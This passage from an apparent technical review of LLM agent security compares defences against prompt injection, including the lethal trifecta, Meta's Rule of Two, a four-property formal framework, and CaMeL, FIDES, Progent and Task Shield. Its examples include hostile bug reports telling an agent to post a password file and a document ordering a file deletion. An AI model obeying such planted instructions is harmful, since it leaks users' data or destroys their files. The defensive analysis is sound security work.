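Each guarantee is only as good as the rules or design behind it. Shahriar and colleagues' survey of 274 papers on agent security also found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens. FIDES, for example, needs extra model calls to read hidden data.

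### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to write detailed rules can instead check whether an agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

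Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses, extends this idea beyond stolen data. In the version given by the security company Sophos on the news site SC World, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It accesses sensitive systems.
- It changes something outside itself.

An agent that reads public bug reports and can restart a company's servers has all three. It may hold no private data, so it wouldn't meet the conditions of the trifecta, but a hostile bug report could still cause an outage by getting the agent to restart the servers.

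These rules are easy to apply because a developer needs only a list of the agent's tools. Sophos objects that the agents people want have all three properties: they read a user's data, take in information from outside and act on it. The agent that sends Bob his document does all of this, and so does almost any useful email assistant. Companies that remove one of the properties may end up with an agent nobody wants to use.

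The objection is right about whole agents, but an agent doesn't need all three abilities at every moment. FIDES in effect applies the rule to each step. An agent may have tools for reading public web pages, opening private files and posting publicly, and it loses the ability to post only after it has used the other two. Work that stays with public data, or with trusted private data, can go ahead uninterrupted. The agent still can't proceed on its own with tasks that need all three at once, so a person has to decide.

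According to the same article, Google found prompt injections on public web pages, including attempts to steal data, and reported that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Why the same action can be safe or harmful

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) explain why lists of forbidden actions work badly for agents. If a user asks an agent to clear out old drafts and the file with ID 13 is one of them, deleting it is correct. If the user asks for a summary of some documents and one of them contains an instruction to delete file 13, deleting the file is an attack. A filter that looks only at the words of the delete command has to allow both deletions or block both.

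They define the context of an action at step t as

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G).

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, M is the agent's memory and E is the state of the outside world. S_auth is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, such as a logged-in user. G records which sources may access which others. An action is secure only if it has four properties in that context:

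- **Task alignment:** the agent is pursuing a goal that the user is allowed to set.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves that goal.
- **Source authorisation:** the instruction came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** information moves only where permissions allow.

Deleting file 13 during the summary violates two of the four properties, because the instruction came from a document instead of the user and the deletion doesn't help to summarise anything. A user who tells a company's agent to ignore the limits in its system prompt violates a third, task alignment, and an agent that shows one customer another customer's calendar violates the fourth, data isolation.

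To check all this, a system would need to identify which text caused the model to act, where that text came from and what purpose the action serves. Siu and colleagues treat these as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. CaMeL's design covers the first two, because only the user's request reaches the model that plans, but it doesn't assess purpose. Progent approximates that assessment by having a model write rules for each task.

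Another defence, Task Shield, checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.07% while the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks. That attack success rate is close to Progent's, but Costa and colleagues classify Task Shield as a heuristic, which can't give a firm guarantee.

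Siu and colleagues argue that a defence must verify all four properties to tell attacks from legitimate requests. That's correct in principle, but a practical system doesn't need to identify every case. Like CaMeL, it can allow calls that are clearly safe, block those that are clearly unsafe and ask about the rest. The framework is more useful for finding gaps in tests. The conference version of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* points out that benchmarks reset the context between tests. So they miss attacks that plant something in the agent's memory in one session and use it in another. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that benchmarks adopt the four properties.

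### Use in products

An August 2026 article on SC World stated that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Sophos' own copy of the article, *Inside the lethal trifecta*, seems to be several months older. The claim was still roughly right in August but needed a qualification.

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Microsoft Agent Framework. Developers can turn on the labels and a separate reading model, a form of the Dual LLM pattern. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add label tracking to Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line.

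Both features are experimental and off by default, and neither is CaMeL itself. The Copilot CLI feature covers only some tools of GitHub's own MCP server, and Agent Framework is a library for developers rather than a finished product. So this kind of protection was apparently still not standard in the major agents, although testing had begun in a product family that includes one of the products on Sophos's list.

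Microsoft's example for Agent Framework is an agent that sorts bug reports. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model doesn't recognise the attack and reads the file, the contents carry a private label, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person.

This protection depends on developers labelling their tools, because FIDES currently treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a web search tool, a hostile page could trigger any action. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. They should, because a forgotten label would then show up as a task that stops working, as mistakes in allowed lists do.

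Broad labels can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server marks everything from a private repository as trusted, including files and issues. If an employee pastes a customer's email into an issue there, any hostile instruction in the email also counts as trusted. Labelling each piece of text by its original author would be more accurate, but the server can't identify the author of pasted text.

Another problem is that labels accumulate. After the agent reads one untrusted bug report, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. In a long session, the user may face so many approval requests that they turn the checks off.

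### From a fuzzing finding to a permission rule

People write the rules for CaMeL and FIDES, and Progent derives most of its rules from the user's request. None of these systems gets its rules from security tests, and nobody seems to have shown a system that automatically turns a fuzzer's finding into a permission rule.

Two of the evaluations come close. Costa and colleagues turned a list of known attacks into labels by marking fields as untrusted wherever AgentDojo had an attack. A fuzzer such as VeriGrey could supply a similar list for a real agent by recording which emails, files or tool results carried its successful injections. The Progent team also wrote rules by hand for a second benchmark, ASB, and these reduced the share of attacks that got through from 3.9% with the automatic rules to zero. People who know the attacks can evidently write rules that stop them, at least in a benchmark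 with a fixed set of attacks.

Automating this would be easiest for a single harmful call. Suppose a fuzzer gets an agent to email the contents of a user's inbox to a stranger. A program could read the call from the fuzzer's record and write a rule that forbids it. Progent's solver could confirm that the rule only removes permissions, so it could take effect without approval.

It is hard to decide how broad the rule should be. The next attacker will get around a rule that forbids only the stranger's address by using a different one, but forbidding all email would take away a tool that users need. The right rule is probably to allow only addresses that the user has named or approved, but a record of the attack doesn't contain that information. A language model could suggest the rule, and a developer would then have to test it on ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

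Chains of tools are even harder to control with these rules. In ChainFuzzer's patch-finding example, a Progent rule for the execution tool could check only a harmless-looking file path. A FIDES rule could block the execution of anything untrusted, but only if the label stays with the file. FIDES can keep the label attached when tools declare what they read and write. But a shell command could write to almost any file, so once the agent has read a web page, the system would have to either treat every file as untrusted or accept that some labels will be missing.

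Like an automatic repair agent, a model that writes rules from findings has to read hostile text, and an injection could manipulate it. A check like Progent's would be especially useful here because a rule that can only remove permissions can't give the attacker new access, though it might still be useless or break a legitimate task.
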